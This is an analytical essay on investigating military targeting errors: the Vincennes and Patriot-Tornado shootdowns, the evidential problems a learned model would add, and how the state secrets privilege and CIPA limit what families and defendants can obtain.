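Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai with 290 people on board, left Bandar Abbas on the morning of 3 July 1988. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away. Several crew members came to believe that an F-14 fighter was diving at them. The captain, Rogers, fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing everyone on board.

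US Central Command assigned a member of its staff, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, to investigate its own operation. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them. His main evidence was a set of magnetic tapes from Aegis, the combat system that tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles. The tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and altitude second by second, along with the transponder signals that Aegis had matched to it. They also recorded which buttons many of the operators had pressed, so analysts could work out what those operators had on their screens.

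A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July. The Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day and copied everything except a small part of one tape, which it considered non-critical.

The tapes held altitude readings from the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder. Both showed the airliner climbing steadily until the first missile hit, although the ship's crew remembered the flight differently.

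| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The recollections come from several people, but together they describe a dive. At least one of the wrong numbers seems to have been a real reading from later in the flight. Thirty-three seconds after the first missile hit, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that a supervisor had remembered this figure as coming from before the impact.

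The tapes also helped to explain why the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. Civilian airliners answer radar queries in transponder Mode III, whereas Mode II is for military aircraft. Early in the flight, the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, although Aegis had matched only a civilian code to Flight 655. He had read the Mode II code on a separate device, which did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. According to the tapes, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the device was still querying the area around the airport, where a parked military aircraft could have answered. General Crist, who led Central Command, found this plausible but noted that nobody could verify where the signal came from.

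It was harder to explain why sailors reported a dive while their screens showed a climb. Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the data fit. He also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the sailor calling out the airliner's shrinking range left out the altitude and listeners mistook the range for the altitude. The public version of his report lists no recording of the ship's internal voice circuits, so Fogarty had to reconstruct what people said from their testimony.

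A more serious gap in the tapes was that analysts could not extract data from the Aegis display system, so they could not determine what the captain and his two senior warfare officers did at their consoles. The missing data might have shown whether any of them looked up an outdated track number, a possible cause that the public text does not discuss. The ship first reported the airliner as track 4474 and later as track 4131. About two minutes before the launch, the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away, and an operator called up its data for five seconds. Anyone still looking up 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share the number 4131.

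The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and he issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on without checking his own screen. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching the ship and had not answered any warnings. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Fogarty thought a captain who relied only on the Aegis data might not have fired.

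### What the Pentagon removed

The Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Empty brackets mark the deletions, many of which are names. The censors also removed details of Iranian F-14 flights, many entries in the minute-by-minute timeline and most of the section on the rules of engagement. A heading on "combat systems doctrine", which would cover the settings the crew had entered into Aegis, has no text beneath it.

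A careful reader can partly reconstruct some of the deletions. For example, Fogarty's first opinion on the air engagement is blank, but Crist's comment on it remains and is about how the crew came to identify an F-14.

Iran understandably suspected a cover-up. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in its written argument, *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), it complained of hundreds of deletions. It noted that five timeline entries were missing from the minute in which sailors on a nearby US frigate, the Sides, judged the aircraft to be a commercial flight. But the deletions run through the whole timeline, and the censors left in both the sailors' judgement and the moment when an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain that it was a "possible" commercial aircraft.

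### What ICAO and Iran could check

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, ordered its own investigation on 14 July 1988. Its report is dated 7 November, according to ICAO's published excerpts (1989). *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), which ICAO sent to the court, says that ICAO's governing council thanked all parties for cooperating fully. But according to Iran, the United States gave ICAO only the declassified version of Fogarty's report. Iran complained that ICAO had copied large parts of this version, often without attribution, and had almost no other source for its account of events aboard the Vincennes.

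ICAO could check the Iranian account directly. It examined the airliner's maintenance, the crew's licences and the recorded conversations with air traffic control. At exactly 06:54 universal time, the pilot reported that he was leaving 12,000 feet. The Aegis tapes put the airliner at 12,370 feet at the start of the same minute. Records from two hostile states therefore both show it climbing less than half a minute before the launch. Fogarty already knew of the pilot's message when he wrote his report, so the comparison was not blind. But the Navy had no obvious reason to invent a climb that made its own crew look worse. The climb also contradicted the Pentagon's first account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had at first described a diving plane, flying at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor.

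HMS Beaver, a British warship, also recorded the US Navy's radio warnings on the civilian distress frequency and handed over the recordings. Two other allied ships heard nothing, and neither did the ground stations that Iran cites, so Iran questioned whether the United States had sent the warnings. The Beaver's recordings are good evidence that it had, but they don't establish that the pilots could have known the warnings were meant for them. ICAO found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Iran notes that this request came 39 seconds before the plane was destroyed.

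The deletions in Fogarty's report left ICAO and Iran without firm evidence on whether the Vincennes could hear the airliner talk to air traffic controllers. ICAO found that the ship had no means of doing so. Iran replied that Fogarty had mentioned a limited number of suitable radios on US ships. The sentence in his report that describes these radios has words missing on either side of "VHF", the band that controllers use. A senator later asked Fogarty how the United States knew so much about the airliner's messages, and he said he could answer only in closed session.

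Iran's best argument came from the data that the Pentagon did publish. The ship's radio warnings gave the airliner's altitude as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000, so somebody on board was reading the screens correctly. Iran concluded that the crew had known all along that the aircraft was climbing. But the last published warning to give an altitude came when the airliner was about 20 miles away, and according to Fogarty, the false reports to the captain began at about 15 miles. The ship still reported correct altitudes to others in the last two minutes, which shows that the right figure was available on the Vincennes, but not that it reached the captain.

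The airliner's flight recorders could have provided another check on the altitude. Fogarty asked Iran for the "black box" through diplomatic channels, but Iran told the court that searchers had never recovered it, probably because of strong currents.

### The rule that matched a Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a US Patriot battery tracked it and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

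The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's software classified an object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending without a working transponder met every criterion. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

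The Patriot battery queried the Tornado before firing and received no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which might not have triggered a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew could have tried a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes. It had trouble getting them, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

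The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, studied Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in range of so many batteries, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen. Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, which the US Army Research Laboratory counts as 18% of all their engagements.

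### How far an ally could look

The Ministry of Defence lists the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses among the board's evidence, but no recording from the Patriot battery. However, the board established that the battery's encrypted query equipment was working throughout the engagement, so the board had either seen American data or accepted an American analysis.

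The British inquiry did receive some American technical data. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts explains why the inquiry took 12 months instead of the target of 14 weeks. The board had to wait for a study of the Tornado's transponder, and it had difficulty obtaining American data in a format that British systems could read. The ministry nevertheless praised the US Army's "excellent co-operation". Both accounts may be accurate, since the Army could have cooperated willingly and still sent files that took a long time to decode.

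Cooperation was worse after a US A-10 attack aircraft killed a British soldier in the same month. According to the committee, Britain had to press the United States to declassify its report, and a heavily redacted version came out in September 2005, two and a half years after the death.

The British board learned enough about a classified American system to criticise its programming in public, but had no power to change the system. It could only recommend that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up. US Central Command put more weight on the British side of the failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found that the missile crew had followed existing procedures. The British board accepted both points, but also listed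 the breadth of the criteria, the missile crew's training and the missing codes as contributory factors.

### Access and independence

| Investigator | Relation to the force that fired | Evidence it could use | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogarty | On the staff of the command in charge | Aegis tapes, crew, secret intelligence | 53 pages with deletions |
| ICAO | UN agency with no part in the incident | Air traffic recordings and the declassified US report | Its own report |
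| RAF board of inquiry | Ally, and the service that lost the aircraft | Wreckage, data recorder, US witnesses, some US data | A six-page summary |
| Defense Science Board | Adviser to the US defence secretary | Briefings from the armed services and manufacturers | A short summary of a classified report |

The investigators with the best access in 1988 were also the least independent, and their government had a strong interest in the result. John Buche, a US diplomat who dealt with ICAO, recalls in ADST's oral history *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that Washington was "in full damage-control mode". Fogarty's opinions, for example that Iran must share the responsibility, therefore deserve some caution. His account of the flight itself is much easier to trust, because he published the altitudes, times and radio warnings in enough detail for Iran to use them against the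 United States.

The British board was more independent of the force that fired, but outsiders have less information with which to check its findings. The public summary does not give the speeds or angles in the Patriot criteria, or identify which of them the Tornado met only narrowly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*, the ministry will release no further details because the families of both airmen asked it not to.

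The recordings also differed in quality. The head of Aegis work at Dahlgren called the Vincennes data "as good as any" his analysts had seen. For the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. A good flight recording was enough to show that the Vincennes crew had made a mistake, but investigators of the Tornado shootdown also needed to know how the software had classified the aircraft from its flight path.

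### When a learned model replaces the rule

The British board could answer that question because the label came from a fixed rule. An engineer with access to such a rule can check the Tornado's speed, descent and missing transponder reply against each criterion, then change one fact and see whether the label changes. The board found, for example, that an encrypted transponder reply would have prevented the classification, and that a later point on the flight path would probably have produced a different label.

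Suppose the battery had used a model trained on thousands of radar tracks of missiles and aircraft. Investigators could not find a rule about transponders by reading its weights. They would have to run the model again on the Tornado's track, with and without a transponder reply, and compare the outputs. As with any replay, they would need the exact version in use that night, its settings, and the radar data in the form the model received it. A tape like the one from the Vincennes, which held processed tracks, might not be enough. If the model worked from raw radar signals, investigators would need those signals, which take up far more storage, so the Army might not keep them.

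Fixed rules need some of this too, since the Patriot criteria were also a particular version and the codes that nobody had loaded were settings. But engineers may be able to rebuild a lost rule from the design documents, whereas retraining a model on the same data usually won't reproduce lost weights, and the new model may treat the Tornado differently.

The cause of the error would also be harder to find with a learned model. The board could trace the broad criteria to a decision to cover missiles worldwide. In a learned model, the equivalent decision would be the choice of training examples. Investigators might discover that the data contained few friendly aircraft with broken transponders, but they would have to retrain the model with more such examples to test whether this had caused the mistake.

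An investigator with access to a learned model can quickly run the recorded tracks of thousands of friendly flights through it and count how often it would have mistaken one for a missile. An engineer could do the same with a rule-based system if the software still ran and the tracks survived. In either case, an ally would need the other state's permission to run the test. The British board could tell the public that the Patriot criteria were "very broad" without disclosing them. To make a similar statement about a secret model, the board would first need permission to test it.

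## Civil lawsuits blocked by state secrets

The British officers who investigated the loss of the Tornado depended on what the US Army chose to share. A bereaved family that sues is in a stronger position because a court can normally order the other side to hand over its documents, but the US government can resist such an order by invoking the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set the rules for the privilege in 1953, in a case about a bomber crash. More than fifty years after the crash, a victim's daughter bought a copy of the withheld accident report online, so outsiders can now compare the government's claim of secrecy with the report.

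### The bomber crash and the widows' suit

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off from Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed near Waycross, killing nine of the 13 people on board, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages from the US government for its employees' negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

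As Chief Justice Fred Vinson recounts in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government first argued that Air Force regulations kept all accident reports confidential, but the trial judge rejected this. The Secretary of the Air Force then filed a formal claim of privilege, which added that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security. He offered instead to let the widows question the three survivors about anything unclassified, at the government's expense. The judge wanted to read the papers himself before deciding. When the government refused to show them to him, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

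An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three. Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but he also rejected the idea that a judge may always insist on seeing it. If the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should accept the government's claim without reading the document, even privately in chambers. The other side's need for the evidence affects how hard the judge should probe the claim, but no need can override the claim once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

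Vinson thought the report might well refer to the equipment, since the flight's purpose was to test it. He also thought the widows' need for the report was weak. Nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash, so they could have tried to prove the cause by questioning the survivors. They apparently did so after the ruling, according to *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which Clement, Keisler and other government lawyers filed in a later case. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

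### What the report contained

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died on the B-29. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* (2004) describes how, in February 2000, she came across a website selling old Air Force accident reports. The Air Force had made its reports up to 1955 public four years earlier. She paid $63 for 220 pages, hoping to learn about her father's secret work, and was disappointed to find almost nothing about it. But she read that the pilot had shut down the wrong engine and that maintenance staff had not fitted heat shields against a known fire hazard.

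*Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case* (Stephens, 2003), a trade newsletter article, also reviewed the papers and found no obviously sensitive material. The investigating board had blamed the Air Force for failing to carry out orders to modify the exhaust assembly, the apparent source of the fire, and for not briefing the civilians on emergency procedures. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, the papers did mention "secret electronic gear" but gave no details.

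The families argued that Air Force officials had lied to the courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear them in 2003, so they brought a new suit for the money the widows had given up, which they put at more than $1 million after interest. A trial judge dismissed the suit, and the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. Its opinion, *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), defines fraud upon the court as an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that succeeds in deceiving it. Because the families accused officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' words could not reasonably be read as truthful.

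The decision depended on what "its" referred to in the Secretary's objection to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families said it meant the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned. Aldisert thought it more natural to read "its" as referring to the aircraft, and the report contained plenty about how the B-29 worked. He added that the widows' lawyers had read the sentence this way in their original brief to the Supreme Court. On that reading the claim was true, so there was no perjury or fraud.

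Aldisert therefore decided only whether the sworn statements could be true, not whether the report had contained military secrets. He said that a court asked to decide the second question would owe the government some deference, since nobody could now be certain what might have interested a Soviet spy. The Supreme Court refused to review the case in 2006.

### Two journalists and an alleged kill list

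In March 2017 two journalists sued the US government because they believed it had approved killing them. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, had interviewed Osama bin Laden for Al Jazeera. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American, reported on rebel groups in Syria. Courthouse News reported that both men were convinced a flawed algorithm had selected them as targets.

Zaidan's evidence was that his name appeared in SKYNET. The complaint described this as a US intelligence document that identified potential terrorists from metadata, meaning patterns in communications, writings, social media posts and travel. Parts of it, including his name, had appeared online. His job required him to talk to people connected with terrorists, so his metadata could easily have resembled theirs.

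In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's argument that Zaidan could not cite a leaked document that might be classified. But she dismissed his claims because he had not linked SKYNET to the kill list. He named no one on the SKYNET list whom the United States had tried to kill. The other plaintiff, Kareem, had survived five explosions in Syria in the summer of 2016, one of which he blamed on a Hellfire missile fired from a drone. Collyer thought this made it plausible that the United States had targeted him, and she let his constitutional claims proceed, including the claim that he had a right to be heard before his government killed him.

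Neither man had evidence for every step of the alleged process. Zaidan could point to an output of the data analysis but not to an attack. Kareem could describe attacks, but he had no document connecting them to an algorithm. The government offered to consider a written submission from Kareem, but he declined and asked to see its information first so that he could rebut it. The government invoked the state secrets privilege in January 2019.

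Collyer's ruling, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kareem v. Haspel* (2019), shows how the privilege works:

1. **The formal claim.** The head of the department that controls the information must make the claim after considering it personally. The acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence each signed two declarations, one public and one classified.
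2. **The danger.** The judge asks whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. Collyer read the declarations, which is not the same as reading the underlying evidence. She found that the privilege covered whether the United States had targeted Kareem and why, how it chose targets, and whether it had carried out the five strikes. A man who knows he is a target can change his habits, and the answers could also reveal intelligence sources.
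3. **The effect on the case.** The judge must dismiss the suit if the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secrets, if the government cannot defend itself without them, or if going on would risk exposing them. Collyer found that all three applied.

Collyer called Kareem's need for the information "unquestionably strong", but under *Reynolds* that meant only that she had to examine the government's secrecy claim more closely. Kareem asked for the protective procedures that criminal courts use for classified evidence. She refused because those procedures apply when the government is prosecuting someone, and Kareem was suing the government.

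The federal appeals court in Washington set aside her ruling on the privilege. Henderson (2021), writing for the court in *Kareem v. Haspel*, ordered the case dismissed on a different ground, that Kareem lacked standing. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an injury traceable to the defendant. Syria and Russia were also bombing the areas where Kareem worked, and his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain the missile was a Hellfire. Two strikes had hit his employer's office, and the others had hit places where other people were present. Henderson thought Syrian government forces or their allies were more likely to have carried out the attacks. Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

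Henderson's doubts about the evidence are reasonable, since a reporter in a war zone may well survive several bombings that were not aimed at him. But it is hard to see what better evidence the plaintiff could have collected. The appeals court lets plaintiffs make allegations "on information and belief" when the defendant holds the facts, if they can give some factual basis. For someone harmed by a secret algorithm, much of that basis is inside the system. Cen and colleagues found the same circular problem in litigation over commercial software, but in those cases a judge can at least order the company to answer.

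### The Supreme Court's decisions of 2022

The Supreme Court ruled on the privilege twice more in March 2022 and sided with the government both times. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his detention in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held him there. The Supreme Court still let the government block the testimony, because if people who had worked for the CIA confirmed or denied that it had a detention site in Poland, the CIA would in effect be doing so itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented and cited the *Reynolds* accident report as a reason for judges to check the government's secrecy claims.

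In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance law lets judges examine some secret evidence in private, and a lower court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but left open whether the privilege justified dismissing the whole case.

*Zubaydah* is probably the more important decision for a suit over military AI. Even if newspapers had reported that a certain model was in use, the government could still refuse to confirm it and could try to stop the supplier's engineers from testifying. *Fazaga* suggests that if Congress wanted private review by a judge to replace the privilege, it would have to say so clearly.

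As of 2026, no US court appears to have decided how the state secrets privilege applies to an AI model's weights or logs. The closest guides are two older cases about weapons technology. An engineer at the defence contractor TRW alleged that the company had faked tests of a missile defence technology that could not tell missiles from decoys. According to Stephens, a court dismissed her suit in 2003 after the government said that key evidence would endanger national security. The families of 37 sailors killed on the frigate Stark had earlier sued the contractors responsible for its antimissile system, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the privilege defeated their suit too. In both cases the plaintiffs wanted to know whether a secret system had worked, as would the family of someone killed by a classified model.

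### The two arguments, tested on the accident report

The government argues that small details can reveal significant capabilities. A fact that looks harmless to a judge may fill a gap in what a foreign intelligence service knows, and officials who study that service are more likely than the judge to notice. This argument applies well to AI, because an enemy could infer how far a system's sensors can see from a log showing that the system ignored a van at 900 metres and flagged it at 600.

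The B-29 report did contain details of this kind. It named the squadron running the electronics project and stated that the mission needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. But a censor could have blacked out those lines and left the passage about the exhaust. The trial judge in *Herring* answered that the B-29's faults and their remedies were also sensitive. That answer is not absurd, because B-29s were in combat in Korea while the widows' case went through the courts.

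This is hard to reconcile with other facts, though. Clement and colleagues told the Supreme Court that they knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified at the time. The Soviet Union had also copied the B-29 from bombers that landed on its territory in 1944. The precise repair instructions might still have been worth protecting, but it is difficult to see what an enemy would have gained by learning that the Air Force had not followed them.

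Critics of the privilege argue that it can hide negligence, and in this case it did, since the withheld report blamed the Air Force. It is less clear whether officials intended this. They offered the survivors as witnesses, which would have been an odd way to conceal the cause of the crash. The Air Force's chief lawyer also argued that crews would speak less freely to future accident boards if their statements became public, a reason unrelated to the equipment. The government raised the secret mission only after its general argument for confidentiality had failed. The most likely explanation may be that the Air Force wanted to protect all its accident reports and used the strongest legal argument available.

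If so, the courts could have been misled without anyone lying. Six justices assumed that the report might reveal secret electronics, and no judge read it to check. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, told Stephens that courts should examine such claims more rigorously. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher testified to Congress in support of a 2008 bill that would have set procedures for judges to follow, but the bill did not become law.

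One case cannot show how often the privilege hides mistakes. The number of times it has been used is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times counted 55 uses between 1953 and 1994, while experts cited by Stephens estimated about two dozen in fifty years. Nobody can check most of the privilege claims, because the documents are still secret.

### What a family could obtain

Many families would lose before the court considered the privilege. The Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries suffered in a foreign country or caused by the military's combat activities in wartime, so it would not help the parents in Minab. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the suit against the government because of the combat exception and held that the companies were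 protected for similar reasons.

Domestic claims face obstacles too. Since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred claims for injuries that service members suffer in the course of their duties. The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1984 Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous court, held that this exclusion protected the government from claims that it had negligently certified aircraft as safe. A family that blamed the Pentagon for approving a bad model would probably face the same objection. It would have a better chance if staff had ignored a specific order, as they did with the exhaust on the B-29. Contractors have a separate defence if they built equipment to specifications the government approved and warned the government of the dangers they knew about.

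Suing officials personally is no easier. Anwar al-Aulaqi's father tried it after a US drone killed his son, an American, in Yemen in 2011. According to SCOTUSblog, the Justice Department told the court it would invoke the state secrets privilege if the judge did not dismiss the case. She dismissed it in 2014 without needing to rule on the privilege.

A family in the position of the *Reynolds* widows would have the best chance. Suppose a military aircraft crashes in Georgia today and kills a civilian engineer, and the family suspects that a classified model shut down a healthy engine. The Tort Claims Act would allow the suit. In 1953 the Court could tell the widows to prove their case without the secret equipment, because the equipment had played no part in the crash. In this crash, though, the model is the suspected cause, and a surviving pilot could describe the warnings on the screen but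 could not explain why the model gave them.

The family would therefore need the evidence much more than the widows did, and the judge would have more reason to probe the government's secrecy claim. *Reynolds* does not forbid a judge to read the evidence in private. That would be enough for an accident report and perhaps a log, but a judge can learn nothing by looking at billions of weights. The court would need a computer that can run the model and an expert with a security clearance, and the government could object to both.

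| Guarantee | What the family might obtain | What the government could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Public contracts naming the supplier | The version installed on the day |
| Integrity | An order to preserve the records | The logs, and any hashes that would help to check them |
| Completeness | Testimony about which unclassified records exist | The full list of records |
| Reproduction | Tests of a commercial version of the model, if there is one | The weights, settings and sensor data |
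| Explanation | Maintenance records, wreckage and witnesses | What the model did and why |

With this evidence the family might rule out a mechanical fault and, like the widows, win a settlement. It might still not learn what the model had done. The family would also have to seek a preservation order quickly. Loether could read the 1949 findings because the Air Force had kept them for half a century. A later declassification may help this family little if the aircraft did not record the model's inputs before it crashed.

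## Secret software and secret imagery in criminal trials

The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege in a civil suit and still win, but in a criminal trial it brings the charge, so it can lose the conviction by keeping evidence secret. The Supreme Court held in *Jencks v. United States* (1957) that prosecutors must drop the case if they claim privilege and refuse to obey an order to produce evidence. Congress later wrote a procedure for trials involving classified evidence, which defence lawyers tested in 2016 and 2017 by asking for the code of an FBI hacking tool. A Dutch court faced a related problem in the trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, because US officials said they had detected the missile launch but would not show how.

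### The Classified Information Procedures Act

Before Congress passed the Act in 1980, a defendant who knew secrets, such as a former intelligence officer, could threaten to reveal them in court, and prosecutors could not find out before trial which ones the judge would allow. Under the Act, the judge decides this before trial. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) describes the conflict the Act manages between national security and a defendant's right to government-held evidence that might clear him.

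Suppose the person on duty at the checkpoint had been a civilian contractor, and US prosecutors charged him with manslaughter for shooting the van's driver. He says he followed the software's recommendation. The case would go through these steps:

1. Either side can ask for a pretrial conference about the classified material. If the government requests a protective order, the judge must issue one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*, the order can limit disclosure to members of the defence team with security clearances. The contractor's lawyer might read the logs but be unable to discuss them with an uncleared software expert.
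2. The government can ask the judge, privately and without the defence present, for permission to hand over less than the original. The US District Court for the District of Columbia listed the three options in a 2025 ruling: delete classified items, substitute a summary, or substitute a statement admitting the facts that the secret material would tend to prove.
3. The defendant must give notice of any classified information he expects to reveal at trial. This could include the contractor's own memory of what the screen showed.
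4. The government can request a hearing on whether each item is relevant and admissible, under section 6 of the US Code's *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980). The attorney general can have the hearing held in private. If the judge decides to admit an item, the government can again offer a summary or an admission. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
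5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still block disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the indictment, unless a lesser sanction would serve justice better. The judge can dismiss some of the charges, strike a witness's testimony, or find against the government on the issue that the secret concerns.

The last of these sanctions could be valuable in a trial about AI. If the government refused to release the checkpoint log, the judge could treat it as settled that the software instructed the contractor to fire.

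Much depends on the private stage, when the judge hears only from the government. The defence gets no equivalent session. The US Department of Justice advises prosecutors that requesting a protective order is an excellent opportunity to "begin educating the Court" about the Act and national security.

### What the Playpen defendants asked for

In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, and ran it for about two weeks. Visitors used Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses, so the FBI sent a hacking tool to the computers of people who logged in. The tool sent back identifying details, which agents used to find suspects and search their homes.

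Several defendants asked for the tool's code. Vlad Tsyrklevich, an expert for the defence, divided the tool into four parts: one that got into the computer, one that collected the details, one that gave each computer a unique identifier, and a government server that received the results. The FBI had given him only some of the code that collected the details, which he said was not enough to determine what the tool had done to a defendant's computer.

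The defence wanted the rest for two reasons. First, the tool might have changed a computer's security settings, which could have let a stranger plant illegal files on it. Second, the defence wanted to check whether the details on the FBI's server came from the defendant's computer. Some of the data had travelled unencrypted, and nobody on the defence side had seen the server's software. An investigator could raise the same questions of integrity and identity about an AI system's records.

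Prosecutors answered that the code was irrelevant to what agents had found afterwards. Jay Michaud, a teacher from Vancouver, Washington, had a thumb drive with thousands of images sorted into folders by category, and the prosecutors thought it far-fetched that an intruder had put them there.

### United States v. Michaud

Judge Robert Bryan, who heard Michaud's case and then David Tippens's, set out the dispute over Michaud's request in *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2016). In December 2015 prosecutors agreed to hand over the code but later changed their minds. Michaud's lawyers offered to accept any security measure, including a review by a cleared defence expert at a secure government site, but prosecutors still refused.

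In February 2016 Bryan ordered the government to disclose the code under a protective order. He thought a defendant caught by hacking was entitled to ask how the government had done it, although he admitted that much of the technical detail was "lost on me". The government asked him to reconsider and to look at sensitive evidence in private. He did both on 12 May, and ruled that the government could withhold the full code even from lawyers bound by a protective order.

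Bryan still considered the code important to the defence. The government had argued that the code would reveal nothing helpful and that Michaud was only guessing. Bryan replied that Michaud did not have to accept such assurances, for which the government had offered no convincing expert support. Even code that hurt the defence would be useful, because Michaud could then drop a hopeless argument or negotiate a plea. Michaud was left with a right to review code that the government did not have to produce, which Bryan called an "unusual position".

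On 25 May Bryan excluded the evidence the tool had gathered, as Threatpost's *Judge Tosses Evidence Gathered by FBI's Tor Exploit* reported. The government appealed, but in March 2017 it dropped the charges rather than disclose the code.

The Classified Information Procedures Act played no part in these rulings. According to Motherboard's *How a child porn case became a battle over government secrets*, the defence complained that the government was being inconsistent. Prosecutors said the Act did not apply because the code was not classified, but they relied on classified information when they argued to the judge for keeping the code secret.

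### United States v. Tippens

When Tippens and two other defendants came before Bryan, the government changed its approach and invoked the Act. A prosecutor told Bryan that there had been "a change in status regarding information" since Michaud's case. The court's *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing* (2016), from 31 October, does not explain the change, because the prosecutor said he was limited in what he could disclose in open court.

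By then, prosecutors had handed over the code that generated the identifiers and, they said, all of the code that collected the details. They also offered recordings of the traffic between each defendant's computer and the FBI, which the defence had so far declined to examine. Colin Fieman, Tippens's lawyer, said that part of the collecting code, the server software and the code used to get into the computers were still missing.

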